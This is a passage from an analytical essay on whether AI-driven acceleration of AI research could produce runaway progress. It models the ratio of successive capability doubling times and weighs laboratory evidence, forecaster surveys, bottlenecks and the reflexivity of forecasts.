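years needed for n doublings = (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

| r | Doublings after 2 years | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
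| 0.95 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 21.9 | No limit |

If the first doubling of capability takes one year, growth over the decade depends on r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If r is 1.1, capability grows about 150-fold, and if r is 1, about a thousandfold. If r is 0.9, the doubling times never add up to more than ten years, so the number of doublings grows without limit as year ten approaches. Yet after two years the fastest and slowest cases differ by about a fifth of a doubling, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

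Two effects determine r. Better AI speeds up research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research and AI makes research 1.4 times as fast, r is 1.5/1.4, or 1.07. If AI instead makes research 1.6 times as fast, r is 0.94. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly recast Good's argument as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is used to produce more intelligence.

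A small uncertainty about r therefore becomes a very large spread of outcomes after ten years, which is what the popular claim needs.

The model leaves out compute, experiments, data and physical limits. No real quantity can double infinitely often in ten years, so r would have to rise at some point. New chips need factories, and a training run can take weeks no matter how clever its designer is. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

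The equations that Whitfill and colleagues used to study compute slowdowns show how one of these limits would affect r. In an appendix, they let progress in algorithms depend on both experimental compute and research labour. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, the amount grows in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms, and compute stays fixed. It then follows from their equation that

r = 2^(β − αλ)

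Here β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ is how much additional research effort helps, and α is the weight of labour in that effort, with compute making up the rest. If only compute matters, α is 0 and r is above 1, so progress slows unless developers keep adding chips. r is 0.9 if αλ exceeds β by 0.15, and 1.1 if β exceeds αλ by 0.14. The difference between these cases is too small for researchers to tell from present evidence which one holds.

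### Evidence from programmers and laboratories

Early experiments measured how much AI helped individual programmers. DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?* describes one at Google, in which developers built a logging service in an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it. After adjusting for experience and other factors, the researchers estimated the gain in speed at about 21%, with a wide margin of error. An earlier study found that programmers completed about 26% more tasks with the assistant Copilot. But in a randomised trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

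Those tools are now out of date, but the mismatch between belief and measurement is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask laboratory staff how much AI helps them.

The most detailed evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

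The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That period began around when capability trends sped up in 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to that earlier speed-up.

The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways.

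Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

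Even a firm estimate of the speed-up would not be enough to calculate r, because r depends on whether the pace keeps rising. For a rough calculation, suppose the pace rose smoothly over the past year, the time horizon doubled about three times in that time, and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Then r is the cube root of 1 ÷ speed-up.

| Speed-up over the past year | Implied r | Time until the doublings pile up |
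|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.97 | 9.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 0.89 | 2.8 years |
| 2 times | 0.79 | 1.5 years |
| 2.9 times | 0.70 | 1 year |

If the speed-up was a single step, r returns to 1 and the doublings don't keep getting closer together. The calculation also combines one company's pace with a time-horizon trend for the whole field, so its dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, an assumption on which most of the argument depends.

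In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

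Both statements could be true. Sarma and colleagues point out that a laboratory may need more automation just to maintain its pace, so AI could contribute a great deal without speeding up research. Kavukcuoglu may also have used a looser standard in an interview than the safety report did. The report is better evidence about r because its finding concerns the pace of the whole research process.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks several stages of this process, including how much staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, as well as a capability index. Only the index bears directly on r, since more code and more experiments need not produce better models sooner.

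### What forecasters expect

Shortly after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate. The survey measured progress by effective compute, as Cotra's biological anchors model had. Respondents estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

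The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They also said how their answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Neither group thought AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

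Given events since then, 20% and 8% may have been too low. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024. Another doubling, as METR estimates for Anthropic, would make it about four times the pace before 2024. METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies, would make it about 2.7 times. But the faster pace would have to last two years, and the index doesn't measure effective compute.

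The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They forecast four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The exact numbers deserve little weight because there were only 18 participants, and only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science. Still, it seems people can roughly agree on the chance of an acceleration but have almost no common view of what would follow.

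LEAP's survey on AI research, from November and December 2025, covered more ordinary quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. The experts also expected the share of new hires with at most a year's experience at 15 large technology companies to stay near 7% until 2040, about half its level in 2019 and 2023. They gave a 50% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032.

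In these answers, the experts expect a prosperous industry that needs few beginners, but not runaway progress. They expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. If they are right, electricity and buildings will contribute only modestly to the growth of compute, and most of the growth will have to come from better chips or from giving AI a larger share of existing capacity. But their forecast for hard programming problems went out of date almost at once, so their median forecasts are weak evidence against faster progress.

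### Reasons to doubt a runaway

A research project goes only as fast as its slowest necessary part. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and the steps must follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work on a research project ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the project would go only five times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily make up the remaining 20%.

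Sarma and colleagues describe a more pessimistic view, in which a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Some sceptics add that current models may be unable to invent the new designs that further progress requires. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that very capable systems could find ways around such limits, for instance by designing experiments that need less compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which is evidence against an immediate limit but little evidence about the next decade.

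Another objection is that researchers have always used computers to build better computers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says some observers see AI's role in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Chip design is a good precedent. Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if people could not automate the complex design work it required. Engineers did automate much of that work, and hardware improved fairly steadily for decades rather than explosively. Better computers helped engineers design better chips, but the growing difficulty of making chips roughly offset that help.

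The precedent would no longer apply if AI could replace the engineers as well as their tools. Design software still needed people to decide what to build, so the supply of engineers limited how much it could speed up the work. A capable AI researcher would avoid that limit, because running more copies would require only more compute.

For the same reason, steady past trends are weaker evidence than they look. AI contributed little to AI research for most of 2019 to 2025, so a constant growth rate over that period can't show what happens when it contributes a lot. Speed-ups also don't always come from AI accelerating its own development. The 2024 speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and METR only tentatively attributes later gains to AI.

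Sarma and colleagues also describe the view, associated with the researcher Paul Christiano, that AI will speed up research slightly at first, then modestly, then dramatically. If so, forecasters would have time to notice and revise their forecasts. But the early signs would appear inside a few companies, and METR's experience with redactions shows how little of them outsiders might see.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

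Forecasts of AI are also hard to judge because people act on them, and a prediction can then change the thing it predicts. This effect is called *reflexivity*.

Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest forecasts about it, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other. They put large technology companies' AI investment at more than $300 billion a year. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. A company may also invest without believing a forecast, because it fears that a competitor that does believe it will build the predicted technology first.

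Suppose a milestone would arrive in 2035 if nobody made forecasts, and a prominent forecaster says 2031. If investors respond by spending more and bring the milestone forward to 2033, the forecast is off by two years instead of four. If governments become alarmed and delay it until 2037, the forecast is off by six. To predict the date, even someone who knew everything about the technology would need to know who would believe the forecast and what they would do.

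Good forecasters can look bad when people act on their warnings. If someone gives an AI-assisted attack a 30% chance, and officials prevent it because of that warning, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09, while someone who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. Asking for separate forecasts with and without precautions would be fairer, but only one of them can be tested.

Reflexivity is not new either. Chip makers planned their products around Moore's law, which helped to make it true, and investors' forecasts have always moved share prices. The effect may be stronger for AI because a handful of companies control so much of the spending. Vinge thought regulation would make little difference, since a law in one country would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first. If he was right, forecasts would mostly speed up development, and forecasters could partly correct for that.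 If governments sometimes act together, forecasts could either speed it up or slow it down.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Doublings now take months, so two years could reveal much more about r than the 12-month example suggests. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months at the end of 2026, the model gives these results for the end of 2028.

| r | Doublings in two years | Doubling time at the end |
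|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.4 | 6 months |
| 1 | 6.7 | 3.6 months |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 1.2 months |

These differences are large enough to see if somebody can build long enough tests.

Sceptics of an explosion should change their minds if METR repeats its assessment and finds the pace still rising, at several companies and on work without clear right answers. The superforecasters say they would revise their forecasts if AI succeeded at month-long research projects. The experts in the pilot survey would be more persuaded if a panel of specialists agreed that AI can replace human researchers. They would then put the probability of a threefold acceleration above 50%.

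People who expect an explosion in AI progress should become less confident if AI does most of the research at the leading laboratories but progress continues at its present pace. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long-range forecasts once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That threshold measures how much of the work AI does, so forecasters also need to measure the results.

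OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow from about 2028, which would provide the cleanest test of whether software feedback can sustain progress. If growth in the time horizon slows in the same proportion, Whitfill and colleagues will have been right that compute determines the pace of progress. If the time horizon keeps growing at the same rate while AI does more of the research, software feedback will be much harder to dismiss.
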